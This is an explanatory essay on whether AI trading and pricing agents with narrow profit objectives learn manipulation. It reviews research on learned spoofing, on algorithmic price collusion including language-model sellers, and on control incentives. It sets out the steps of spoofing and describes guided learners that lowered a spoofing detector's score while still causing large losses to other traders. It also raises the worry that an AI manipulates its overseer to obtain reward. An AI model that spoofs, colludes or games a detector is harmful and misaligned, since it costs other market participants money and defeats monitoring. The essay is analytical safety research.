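# What learned spoofing and price collusion show about AI systems given bounded tasks

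## Bounded tasks, learning agents and the markets they enter

Spoofing is posting buy or sell orders that one does not want filled, so that other traders misread supply or demand. United States commodities law forbids it and defines it by the trader's intent to cancel. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a trading program whose only reward was profit into a simulated stock market. Without being told to spoof, the program learned to place and cancel buy orders in a pattern that Byrd's detector, trained on a hand-written spoofer, mostly classified as spoofing.

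Programs like this one do a single job. Some people in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, think a system limited to one task is less worrying than a general agent pursuing goals across the whole world. The learned spoofer and pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are both relevant to that view. How much they count against it depends on what "limited" means and how the programs came to behave as they did.

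### Services and the limits on them

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that people should picture advanced AI as a growing stock of services instead of one powerful agent. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His favorite example is translation, where the system's task is finished once it has translated the text it was given. The system might draw on a great deal of chemistry or history, but only in order to translate. We can call a system like this a "task-scoped service", meaning one that somebody builds and deploys to do one bounded task, as opposed to an agent with open-ended goals.

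A service can still be an agent. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars as both, since they plan and act in the world but pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. He also warned of "nasty scenarios" if someone let a money-maximizing learner act freely on the internet without checks. A trading program confined to one stock has that learner's goal but much of the translator's confinement.

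A lot therefore depends on what "bounded" means. Drexler writes of bounded results, resources and times, and elsewhere of objectives bounded in space, time and scope. These phrases conflate at least five limits, and a system can have one without the others.

- Subject matter: the system handles one kind of problem. An efficient translation system, as Drexler points out, will never plan a vehicle's path.
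- Time: the task ends, and nothing that happens afterwards counts toward success.
- Resources: the system has only so much computing power or information. For a trader, money and stock belong here too.
- Permitted actions: the system can do only what is on a list. Byrd's trader could place and cancel orders, while a restricted version could only buy at once, sell or wait.
- Effects on the world: something restrains what the system changes outside its task. The objective may simply give no credit for distant effects, or it may charge the system for causing them. Drexler proposes both.

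An engineer can limit an AI system's time, resources and actions from outside, by stopping it after a set time or closing an interface. To limit its effects, someone has to decide which effects matter, and a person or another program has to predict or measure them.

### How a program learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The program's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over the long run. The designer writes the reward and the list of actions, and training produces the policy.

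The state of Byrd's trader consists of the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. None of the questions is about the other traders. The trader has six actions: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, refresh such an offer, cancel all open orders, sell everything, or do nothing. It receives the dollars gained or lost when it closes a position, and it pays a small fee for every message it sends to the exchange. Seven yes-or-no answers give at most 128 states, so with six actions, everything the trader learns fits in a table of 768 numbers.

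Q-learning is a simple method for filling in that table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step the program moves the entry some of the way toward

r + γ × (the highest entry in the new state)

where r is the reward it has just received. In Byrd's version the first visit overwrites the entry, and later visits close a smaller share of the gap, down to a tenth. The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against reward now. At 0.9, a dollar one step away counts as 90 cents and a dollar two steps away as 81. At zero, only the immediate reward counts.

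The term with γ gives an action credit for rewards that come later. Suppose that posting an order incurs a 1 dollar fee and leads to a state from which the program has learned to estimate future rewards of 100 dollars. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entry for posting the order moves toward −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, although the order itself has earned nothing. The update is the same whether the 100 dollars comes from somebody filling the order or from other traders bidding because they saw it.

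A program that always took the action with the highest entry would never learn what the other actions are worth, so it also has to explore. Byrd tried two methods. One takes a random action some fraction of the time. The other, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its entry. If two actions have entries of 1 and 0, the program picks the first about 73% of the time. By exploring, a program can find a sequence of actions that no one suggested to it.

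### Trading through an order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in a public list called the limit order book. Offers to buy are called bids, offers to sell are called asks, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. A trader in a hurry can send a market order, which trades immediately against the best offers on the other side, so the trader pays the spread. A trader who waits with a limit order can get a better price, but the order may never be filled.

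Until then the owner can cancel, and often does. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured order flow on Nasdaq in April 2023 for their paper *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023). When the order book for Apple shares was roughly balanced, traders placed about seven buy limit orders per second and cancelled about six. A cancelled order alone is therefore not evidence of spoofing.

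Traders often use volume imbalance in the order book to predict where the price will go. It is the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. With 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero. A new bid for 3,000 shares raises it to (4,000 − 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.6, and Cartea and colleagues call anything above one third "buy-heavy". In their Apple data, market orders to buy arrived at 0.525 a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 a second when it was sell-heavy. This correlation doesn't show how many buyers would follow a planted order, because good news about Apple could both fill the bid side and bring in buyers. But a spoofer who wants to sell relies on this pattern, and in their main model Cartea and colleagues assume that a large order is certain to tilt the book by the next step.

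The trader in that model is a market maker, a firm that makes money by offering both to buy and to sell. None of its seven actions is "spoof", so it can manipulate the market only through a sequence of actions, placing a large order on one side of the book and then an ordinary order on the other. The model also needs a discount factor above zero, because the large order changes other traders' behavior one step later, and a learner that ignored the future would not count that effect. García Arenas (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* reworks the model, uses "spoofing" only when the trader prefers the misleading order to stay unfilled, though misleading orders can also be profitable when they are filled.

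Other experiments do not simulate an order book. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), a formula moves the price up after each purchase and down after each sale, with random noise added. The trader must start and finish with no holdings, so it cannot profit merely by holding an asset that happens to rise.

These three simulated traders work under quite different limits:

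| Limit on | Byrd (trader free to place and cancel orders) | Cartea and colleagues (main model) | Tsaknaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | One stock | One asset | One asset |
| Time | 10 simulated days of training, 10 of testing | None; later reward counts for less | 21 steps |
| Resources | A set quantity of stock | A cap on holdings, and a charge for having them | At most 15 units a step; no holdings at start or end |
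| Permitted actions | Six, including cancelling | Seven | Any purchase or sale within the cap |
| Effects on other traders | None | None | None |

### Two sellers setting prices

The pricing experiments have a simpler setup. Two sellers of similar products each set a price, and customers divide their purchases between them. This repeats for many rounds, and each seller can react to the other's earlier prices.

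Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each one's sales in a round are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If both charge 4, each sells 8 units and earns 32, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Here, that is the competitive price. It is still above cost because the products differ a little and some customers stay with the more expensive one. If one owner ran both businesses, the best common price would be 6, the monopoly price, and each business would sell 6 units and earn 36. Any price above 4 is supracompetitive. A collusion index measures the average price on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), so an average of 5 scores 0.5.

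When both sellers charge 6, each earns 36 and has a reason to cheat. A seller that cuts its price to 4.50 sells 9 units and earns 40.50, while its rival's profit drops to 27. If there is only one round, the cut is more profitable. Over many rounds, whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how the rival responds. If the rival charges 4 forever after, the seller gains 4.50 once but loses 4 in every later round, because the most it can then earn is 32. The same goal of profit therefore favors keeping the price at 6 when the discount factor is above about 0.53 and cutting it when the factor is lower.

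### The argument from profit to means

Put together, the two kinds of market suggest an argument against relying on narrow objectives for safety:

1. The objective names profit, sometimes less a charge for the program's own risk, and nothing else.
2. In these markets, profit depends on how other participants respond to what the program does.
3. Learning by trial and error finds policies that earn through those responses.
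4. Nobody specified that route.
5. So a narrow objective does not confine the means by which a system pursues it.

Premise 1 also describes current practice in experiments with language models. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that trades one asset alongside a single informed rival. The prompt describes how the market works and sets the goal of maximizing total profit over all periods, but it doesn't specify which ways of making a profit are acceptable.

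Premise 2 is about the task and would be true whatever program took it on. Influence through responses, meaning raising one's reward by changing what other actors believe or do, is very common and mostly harmless. A shop does it when it cuts prices to attract customers, and the premise alone does not distinguish this from spoofing.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that could fail in several ways. A learner might never find such a policy, or might find one only if certain actions are available or the discount factor is high enough. It might also learn a policy that looks like influence but makes money some other way.

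Premise 4 can hold to different degrees. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, the designers did not specify spoofing as an action for the market maker, but they gave it actions it could use to spoof. Two of its seven actions are to post a large order and cancel it before the next step.

The conclusion is only about the objective. Someone could accept all five lines and still think that a short enough list of permitted actions, or a penalty for effects on other people, would prevent the same profit-seeking program from causing harm.

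## When a narrow objective rewards changing what others do

Premise 2 of that argument, that profit depends on how other participants respond, is too weak because it is true of almost any business. A farmer who sells at the going rate depends on buyers but doesn't try to change what they believe or do. The argument needs the stronger premise that a program can earn more by changing what others believe or do than by taking their behavior as given. Whether it can depends on the task, and in a small enough market we can work this out before training anything.

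### Predicting, reacting and influencing

A trader is predicting others when it sees many more bids than asks and buys because the price will probably rise. It is reacting to them when it cancels an offer because a large seller has appeared. It is influencing them when it posts a large bid so that they see many bids, buy, and push up the price at which it can sell. All three actions have some effect on the market, since even an ordinary purchase tends to push the price up. But that price rise costs the ordinary buyer money, so the buyer would do better if nobody noticed the purchase. Influence through responses covers only effects that raise the trader's own reward.

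*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) makes a similar distinction between learning and steering. A video platform learns when it uses past data to predict what viewers will watch. It steers when it recommends addictive videos, or favors creators whose videos are consistent, so that the audience becomes easier to predict and to make money from. The paper defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in participants that the firm could cause. Under a mild assumption about the firm's objective, it proves a limit on how much more the firm can gain by steering, and this limit falls as performative power falls. A firm with very little power to change participants therefore does about as well by fitting a model to the data it already has.

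In one market model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have no performative power over customers. Such firms may still change each other's prices.

### The control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility (the score it maximizes), and the rest represent other parts of the world. The decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the diagram also fits a program that acts many times.

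A seller's pricing policy affects its profit directly, and also indirectly by changing the rival's later prices. The cost of raw materials affects profit too, but the policy has no effect on that cost. The policy also affects how much money buyers have left for other things, which doesn't affect the seller's profit.

Of these three variables, only the rival's later prices lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the seller can have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive only on those prices. The seller would like cheaper materials but cannot bring them about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, makes the same point about a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once but has no move that makes this happen. The seller does change the buyers' savings,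 but this is a side effect that earns it nothing. Side effects can still do harm, so the absence of a control incentive doesn't make a system safe.

The path is necessary, but it shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive. To see whether the actual numbers do, take a best policy and compute its expected utility, E[U]. Then compute it again with one alteration. Let the variable X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave the agent's own actions as they were. Writing X_d for that value, the task has a control incentive on X if, for every best policy, some d gives

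E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

Predicting and reacting have their own definitions. A variable has value of information if knowing it in advance would let the agent score higher, and Everitt and colleagues apply this only to variables the decision cannot affect. It has a response incentive if every best policy acts differently when the variable changes. Their example of a system that recommends posts to a user shows the difference. The opinions the user already holds can determine which posts the system should show, but no post can alter what those opinions were. The opinions the user holds after reading the posts lie between the decision and the clicks, so the system can have a control incentive on them. (A designer could try to remove it by paying for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.)

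These diagrams have limits that matter in markets. They don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing one requires knowing the causal relations. They also work poorly when those relations change, and a rival that is still learning may respond differently next month.

### A market with two prices

Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 1 to make. In every round, ten buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The only possible prices are 3 and 4. If both sellers charge 4, each makes a profit of 3 per sale on five sales and earns 15. If both charge 3, each earns 10. If one charges 3 and the other charges 4, the cheaper seller gets all ten buyers and earns 20, and the other earns nothing.

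Suppose a program sets one seller's price, and the rival charges 4 in the first round and afterwards copies the program's last price. With a discount factor of γ, always charging 4 is worth

15 + 15γ + 15γ² + … = 15 / (1 − γ)

Always charging 3 earns 20 once and 10 in every later round, which is worth 20 + 10γ / (1 − γ). Always charging 4 is worth the same when γ is 0.5 and more when γ is higher. Alternating between the two prices earns 20 and 0 in turn, which is worth about 105 when γ is 0.9, less than always charging either price.

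Now suppose the rival stays at 4 whatever the program does. Undercutting then earns 20 instead of 15 in every round, so always charging 3 is best at any discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the totals are:

| Program's policy | Rival copies its last price | Rival stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 150 | 150 |
| Always charge 3 | 110 | 200 |

This comparison gives a general test, which we can call the fixed-response test. We hold other people's responses fixed, find the best policy again, and see whether it has changed. Here the best price changes from 4 to 3, so the task rewards influence. The result is the same whichever price we hold the rival to, because against a rival fixed at 3 the program should also charge 3 and earn 10 instead of nothing. In other tasks, the result might depend on which responses the experimenter holds fixed.

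Under the best policy in this market, both sellers charge 4 in every round, so the program's influence on its rival is hard to see. It influences the rival only in the sense that the rival would have charged 3 if the program had. The policy also doesn't react to the rival's price. Even if the rival had somehow dropped to 3, the program would do best to charge 4 and earn nothing for a round, because the rival would then come back up (135 against 100 for staying at 3). The program could earn more, 200, from a rival that didn't respond to its prices. With this rival, taking the responses into account raises its earnings from 110 to 150.

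The formal definition leads to the same conclusion. The best policy is worth 150. But if the program keeps charging 4 while the rival sets the prices it would have set had the program always charged 3, the program earns 15 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

At a discount factor of 0.4, however, the definition and the test give different results. Always charging 3 is the best policy whether or not the rival responds. It is worth about 27 against the copying rival, and would be worth about 33 if the rival's prices were those that follow from always charging 4. Because these values differ, there is an incentive under Everitt and colleagues' definition, even though the rival's response changes only the score and not the best policy. Predicting behavior requires knowing whether the effect helps, so from here on "control incentive" means that the best policy scores higher because of its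 effect on the variable.

A program can also learn this policy. In one experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a small language model learned to set prices against a rival that copied its last price, in a market with many possible prices. It finished training at 1.01 on the collusion index, about the monopoly price, when the discount factor was 0.9, and at 0.02, about the competitive price, when it was zero. A larger model reached 0.85 and −0.02 with the same discount factors, but it had learned to undercut the rival's last price by a few cents. Over 100 rounds against a copy of itself, that rule drove prices below the competitive level.

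Setting the discount factor to zero is less precise than fixing the rival's responses, because it removes all later reward. In this pricing game, only the rival's reaction carries over from one round to the next, so the two methods have much the same effect. A stock trader also carries its holdings forward, so when a zero discount factor stops it from planning ahead, any change in its behavior might have nothing to do with other traders.

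### Judging a program from its records

Researchers in online learning, which studies programs that choose repeatedly and learn as they go, have met the same problem. They often score a program by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action. The usual version, external regret, assumes that the other side's moves would have stayed the same. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this measure loses much of its meaning when the other side adapts. It compares the program with an impossible situation, in which the program acts differently but the other side still reacts to what it originally did. Their alternative, policy regret, includes how the other side would have responded to the different action.

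In the two-price market, external regret and policy regret rank programs in opposite order. Over 100 rounds without discounting, a program that always charges 4 earns 1,500. Its rival also charges 4 throughout, so external regret is calculated as if the program could have earned 2,000 by charging 3. Given the rival's reaction, it would have earned only 1,010, so its policy regret is zero. A program that always charges 3 has no external regret but a policy regret of 490.

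*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents, any strategy that does well on one measure does badly on the other. It also shows that this conflict disappears when both sides use certain learning algorithms whose choices shift only a little after a few unusual moves. The copying rival does not behave this way, because a single price cut changes its next price completely.

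For the fixed-response test, an experimenter can replace the rival with a recording of its reactions to the seller's old price. The experimenter can then change the seller's price while keeping those reactions the same, which a seller could not secretly do with a live rival.

### Permits, rewards, requires

People who say that a task "leads to" manipulation could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

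The weakest claim is that the task permits influence, meaning that some policy open to the system raises its reward by changing what others do. To show this, we have to vary the system's action and watch how the others respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* does this by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy, and using the same random draws in both, so that any later difference comes from the cut. A correlation in market data, like the one in the Apple orders, is weaker evidence. Cartea and colleagues assume a large order's effect on the book in their main model, so the model can't show how real traders would respond to one.

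A task rewards influencing others if the best policy when they respond differs from the best policy when their behavior is fixed, and earns more than that policy against participants who do respond. Showing that a rival responds, or even that one price cut loses money, isn't enough to establish this. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then switched learning off. When they forced one seller to undercut for a single round, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946. But the high prices were mostly not the sellers' best responses to each other. The best plan against each partner's actual rule earned 17.5% more on average than the policy the seller had learned. Testing only one kind of cut had made keeping prices high look like each seller's best policy.

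Their sellers also show why the choice of what to freeze matters. With learning off, a partner no longer updates its rule but still reacts to prices, so the fixed-response test has to freeze the partner's prices themselves.

A task may reward a behavior that a learner fails to find. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained seller with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until somebody undercut it, and then charge the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut it within four rounds. A program can also make the opposite error and settle on high prices because it stopped exploring before it found something better, so what it learned doesn't by itself show what the task rewards.

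A task requires influence if every policy that does the task acceptably uses influence, so the answer depends on what counts as acceptable. In the two-price market at a discount factor of 0.9, an owner who accepts a policy worth 110 can use a program that always charges 3, but an owner who insists on 120 needs one that influences the rival. Charging 4 always earns less than charging 3 in the current round, and it is worthwhile only because the rival charges 4 in the next round, so every policy worth more than 110 relies on the rival's response. A single acceptable policy that doesn't use influence disproves the claim that a task requires it, but establishing the claim takes a proof or a search through every acceptable policy.

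Taken literally, an instruction to maximize profit allows only the most profitable policy. If that policy involves influencing others, the task requires influence rather than just rewarding it. An instruction to earn a certain amount may leave room for other policies. A task that requires influence is not always flawed, since a fundraiser's job is to change what people do with their money.

### Who or what responds

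In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, X can be any variable, so the same incentive can apply to a person's belief, a number inside a program, or a price set by a formula, even though the word "manipulation" suggests that the target has a mind.

A human trader who mistakes a planted order for real demand has a false belief. The order also makes the estimate wrong in a program that forecasts prices from the order book, though the program may have no beliefs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that an opponent can manipulate some pricing algorithms with low external regret into posting supracompetitive prices. In work on opponent shaping, researchers train agents to change how another agent learns. In some games in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models had to encourage cooperation for longer before they could exploit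 opponents that started out uncooperative.

The rival in the two-price market stores the last price and repeats it. It makes no estimate that could be wrong, and neither does the price formula in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues. A program that profits from either has therefore not deceived anything, but it may still cost people money. For example, the ten buyers spend 40 a round instead of 30 when both sellers charge 4.

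An experimenter can test whether a profit depends on other traders' beliefs or estimates by blocking only the effect on those. For example, the experimenter can hide the planted order from other traders but leave it in the book, where it can still be filled. If the program still makes the profit, the profit didn't depend on anyone misreading the order. Whether the program placed the order because others would misread it is a separate question, about intent.

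The distinction also limits how far results from simple markets carry over. Everitt and colleagues point out that a well-known worry about advanced AI, that it would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, can be understood as a control incentive on the overseer's behavior. In the diagram, the program has the same incentive on its copying rival's behavior. But the rival always responds the same way, so a learner can find out what works in a handful of rounds. A person may respond differently from day to day or notice the manipulation, so a program's success at exploiting a formula does not show that it could learn to exploit a person.

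## Trading agents that learn to spoof

A trader owns some shares that others are offering to buy at $10.00 and to sell at $10.01. Selling at once brings $10.00 a share. The trader can ask for $10.01 instead, but then has to wait for a buyer. Spoofing shortens the wait:

1. The trader posts a large bid at $10.00 and hopes that nobody fills it.
2. The book is now buy-heavy, with many more shares wanted than offered.
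3. Other traders take this as a sign that the price is about to rise, and more of them send market orders to buy.
4. One of those orders fills a small sell order that the trader has posted at $10.01.
5. The trader cancels the large bid or lets it expire.

The trader earns a cent more per share than by selling at once, even if the market price never moves. If other traders raise their bids, the gain can be larger. The risk is that somebody sells into the large bid before the trader cancels it, which leaves the trader with more shares than at the start.

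The same steps work in reverse for buying. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reprints a chart of an alleged case from a notice by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Within 0.6 seconds, large sell orders pushed the price down until a buy order filled, and large buy orders then pushed it up for the resale.

### When spoofing is a market maker's best policy

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, work out when a profit-seeking market maker should follow these steps. The state in their model consists of the market maker's stock, which is negative if it has sold more than it owned, and whether the book is sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy. At each time step, the market maker can post an ordinary buy or sell order for one unit, post a large buy or sell order, buy or sell one unit immediately,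 or do nothing. Unfilled orders lapse before the next time step.

The market maker's score for a step is

change in wealth − α × q²

where q is its stock after the step and α is its inventory aversion, a number that the designer chooses. The model values each unit at the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. A limit order that fills therefore earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. The penalty is α for holding one unit, 4α for two and 9α for three, so the best policy tends to bring the stock back to zero.

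For a market maker that holds stock, the best action changes in a fixed order as α rises. When α is very small, the best action is to post an ordinary bid and keep earning the spread. It then becomes a large bid, a large sell order, an ordinary sell order, and finally a market order that sells a unit at once. The range of α for each action depends on the state of the book, and some ranges can be empty. Cartea and colleagues count it as manipulation when a market maker with stock to sell posts a large bid and then a sell order. This is the best policy if, at the same α, a large bid is best in the current book and a sell order is best once the book is buy-heavy.

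Their theorem needs two conditions:

- In a buy-heavy book, a buy order is less likely to fill than a sell order.
- In a sell-heavy book, a sell order is less likely to fill than a buy order.

If both conditions hold, the best policy manipulates the book at some values of α. It does so when the market maker has stock to sell in a sell-heavy book or stock to buy back in a buy-heavy book. When the book is neutral, it does so in one of those two positions. García Arenas later allowed for large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book, which requires further conditions on how the book changes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that doesn't meet them may still reward manipulation. At a high enough α, manipulation stops being worthwhile because a filled bid costs too much. It also stops being worthwhile as the spread shrinks to zero, because the market maker can then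 sell immediately at no cost.

### The Apple figures

Cartea and colleagues estimated how often limit orders for Apple shares fill within one second:

| Chance of filling | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |
| Buy order | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |

Both conditions hold. In a neutral book, a market maker that posts a large bid raises the chance that its next sell order fills from 0.1286 to 0.1910, or by almost half. But it uses up a second in doing so, and during that second the large bid has a 0.1499 chance of filling. (The model lets at most one unit of it fill.)

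If the market maker's only goal were to sell one unit within two seconds, posting a large bid first would lower its chance of success. Posting a sell order twice in a neutral book works about 24% of the time, while posting the large bid first leaves time for only one sell order, which works 19% of the time. The large bid is worth posting because the market maker also earns half the spread if the bid fills.

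We can see this by adding up two steps for a market maker that starts with two units in a neutral book. The sum leaves out discounting and everything after the second step.

| Plan | Expected income, in half-spreads | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sell order, then sell order | 0.257 | 6.88α |
| Large bid, then sell order in a buy-heavy book | 0.341 | 8.87α |
| The same bid, but the book stays neutral | 0.279 | 9.07α |

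The large bid does better than plain selling when α is below about 4% of half the spread. In the fixed-response test in the last row, where other traders behave as if the bid were not there, it does better only when α is below about 1% of half the spread. Between 1% and 4%, the bid beats plain selling only because other traders react to it. These are just a few of the possible plans. Over two steps, a large sell order followed by a purchase would do slightly better still, by misleading traders in the other direction. The policies in the theorem account for an unlimited future.

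In this calculation, the market maker would prefer the large bid to fill at every α where placing it beats plain selling. By García Arenas's definition, that is manipulation for a round trip (a purchase and a resale), not spoofing. Over a longer period, however, the extra unit incurs a penalty at every step until the market maker sells it. García Arenas computed the best policies with figures for Amazon and Cisco, for a market maker holding two units in a sell-heavy book. Manipulation was best over a range of α, but only the upper part of that range counts as spoofing under the definition, because there the market maker did better if the large bid stayed unfilled. In the lower part, it did better if the bid filled.

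The theorem describes the best policy, and García Arenas assumes that a program will learn that policy. In theory, Q-learning does so if it tries every action in every state often enough and the market's rules stay the same. A real program has limited time, and García Arenas notes that the fill probabilities may change as other traders adapt to it. The two conditions held for Apple, Amazon and Intel on Nasdaq in April 2023, at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds, so the model rewards manipulation in order books like these. But Cartea and colleagues did not observe a program spoofing there, so the market data don't show whether a real program would learn the best policy.

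Using the Amazon figures, Cartea and colleagues let two market makers learn inside the model while trading against each other at half-second steps. When both started with four units, one carried out about 15 manipulative sequences in 50 steps and the other about one. The researchers interpret this as coordination, in which one market maker takes advantage of the books that the other has tilted, so that their large orders don't cancel out.

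### Byrd's market and detector

Byrd filled a simulated market with traders and let them react to orders, rather than assuming that a large order tilts the book. The market had 500 "zero-intelligence" traders, which post bids and offers at random around a private valuation, and 500 value traders, which buy when the price is below their own valuation and sell when it is above. Another 10 traders, the ones a spoofer would have to mislead, used the order book's imbalance to predict the next price move.

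Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought stock and posted bids slightly below the best bid. It then waited for other traders to bid the price up, moving its own bids along so that nobody filled them. Finally, it sold the stock and cancelled the bids. In 1,160 simulated days with different settings, the spoofer made money and hurt the traders that read the order book.

The spoofer's orders also provided training data for the detector. Byrd cut the traders' records into 2.6 million runs of 20 actions, about 3% of them from the spoofer. A neural network learned to tell the spoofer's runs from the rest using only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. It did not use the price, the size of the order, the profit or anyone's reaction. On a held-out fifth of the runs, it missed one spoofing run and wrongly flagged 36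 others. That is nearly perfect within this market, but a score near 1 means only that a trader's actions followed a sequence typical of this particular spoofer.

Before training any learner, Byrd wrote two more fixed traders that used only the learner's observations and actions. The honest one earned an average of $517 a day, and the spoofing one, which needed only six rules, earned $48,627. The later result is less surprising because Byrd had already confirmed that a short, profitable spoofing policy existed. One of the learner's seven yes-or-no questions is whether the market has moved since it placed an unfilled order, which a spoofer needs to know to keep its bid near the top of the book.

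### What the learners did

The restricted learner could not post a waiting bid, so it had nothing to cancel. After training it earned $405 a day, and its detector score was almost exactly zero.

The unconstrained learner could take all six actions and had the same goal. Byrd trained it with waiting bids of different sizes. It earned $23,644 a day with bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with bids for 1,500, and $61,764 with bids for 2,500. Its average detector score across all sizes was 0.755. Byrd then trained two guided learners, which could take the same six actions but also received feedback from the detector.

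| Trader | Average detector score | Own profit per day | Average result for a book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner (bids for 2,500) | 0.755 (all sizes) | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner guided through its actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
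| Learner guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The last column leaves out the book-reading trader closest to the exchange, which reacted fastest and usually lost much less.

Multiplying these per-trader averages by the number of traders shows where the money went. With bids for 2,500 shares, the ten book-reading traders together lost about $7 million a day. The learner kept less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders, who sold to the misled traders at high prices or bought from them at low ones. The learner's profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm. When the bids grew from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, its profit fell by half while the average book-reading trader's loss rose from $546,697 to $756,587.

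Byrd's experiment is better evidence about learning than the theorem is, because a program found the policy by trial and error in 10 simulated days. It is less conclusive about why the policy was profitable. Comparing the unconstrained learner with the restricted one doesn't isolate the effect of misleading others, since the restricted learner also lost the honest uses of a waiting bid, such as buying a little more cheaply. Neither of the honest traders in the table used waiting bids. Byrd did not run a fixed-response test, which would keep all six actions but stop the ten book-reading traders from reacting to the learner's bids.

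The results for different bid sizes partly make up for this. The book-reading traders respond to the amount on each side of the book, and changing only the size of the waiting bid changed their losses more than sixfold. Losses of that size are hard to explain if the learner merely bought its stock a few cents more cheaply. The learner itself had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suggests happened when somebody filled its misleading bids. If so, the learner benefited from displaying the bids but lost money when they were filled, which fits García Arenas's narrower definition of spoofing.

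### A low score with losses remaining

With the two guided learners, Byrd tried to prevent spoofing while keeping the flexible list of actions. One method reduced the reward for closing a position at a profit by multiplying the profit by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 gain after a run of actions that scored 0.9 counted as $10. Before each choice, the other method computed the score the learner's recent history would have with each candidate action added. It then made the learner less likely to pick an action that would make the history look like spoofing, even if the action's estimated reward was high.

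Both methods brought the detector score below 0.1, and both learners still earned around fifty times as much as the restricted learner. Byrd defines spoofing here as a high detector score, and concludes that the learners remained profitable "without learning to spoof".

The other traders' losses make this conclusion doubtful. Book-reading traders still lost an average of about $84,000 to $86,000 a day against the guided learners. That is roughly a ninth of what they lost to the unconstrained learner with its largest bids, so the guidance helped. But it is more than 47 times what they lost to the restricted learner, and over half of what they lost to the fixed spoofing policy. The guided learners' results are close to those of the unconstrained learner with bids for 750 shares, which earned $23,644 while book-reading traders lost $118,565 on average.

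A low score alongside such losses has at least two possible explanations. The guided learners may have spoofed only occasionally, or they may have found a sequence of orders that misled the same traders but did not resemble the handwritten spoofer's, for example by leaving bids in place for longer before cancelling. A large waiting bid tilts the order book whether or not the trader later cancels it, and the detector doesn't account for the bid's size. Byrd doesn't break down the guided learners' orders in a way that would settle this, and acknowledges that guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". Finding out whether the harm had gone would require measuring what happens to the other traders, as Byrd's table does.

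### Spoofing supplied by the designer

Some studies that combine spoofing with reinforcement learning are often cited alongside Byrd's but address a different question. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models an investor who moves around a small grid whose cells represent levels of portfolio growth. One blocked cell represents a lack of people to trade with. The investor can take ordinary actions such as "Buy", or use "Manipulative Buy" to move the obstacle out of the way. From one cell, the investor can reach the goal in two manipulative purchases or four honest steps.

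Manipulation was among the best actions in most cells when it cost the same as honest trading. When the researchers raised its cost from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, it was no longer best in any cell. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective. Even with only a 10% chance of moving the obstacle, it remained among the best actions in several cells.

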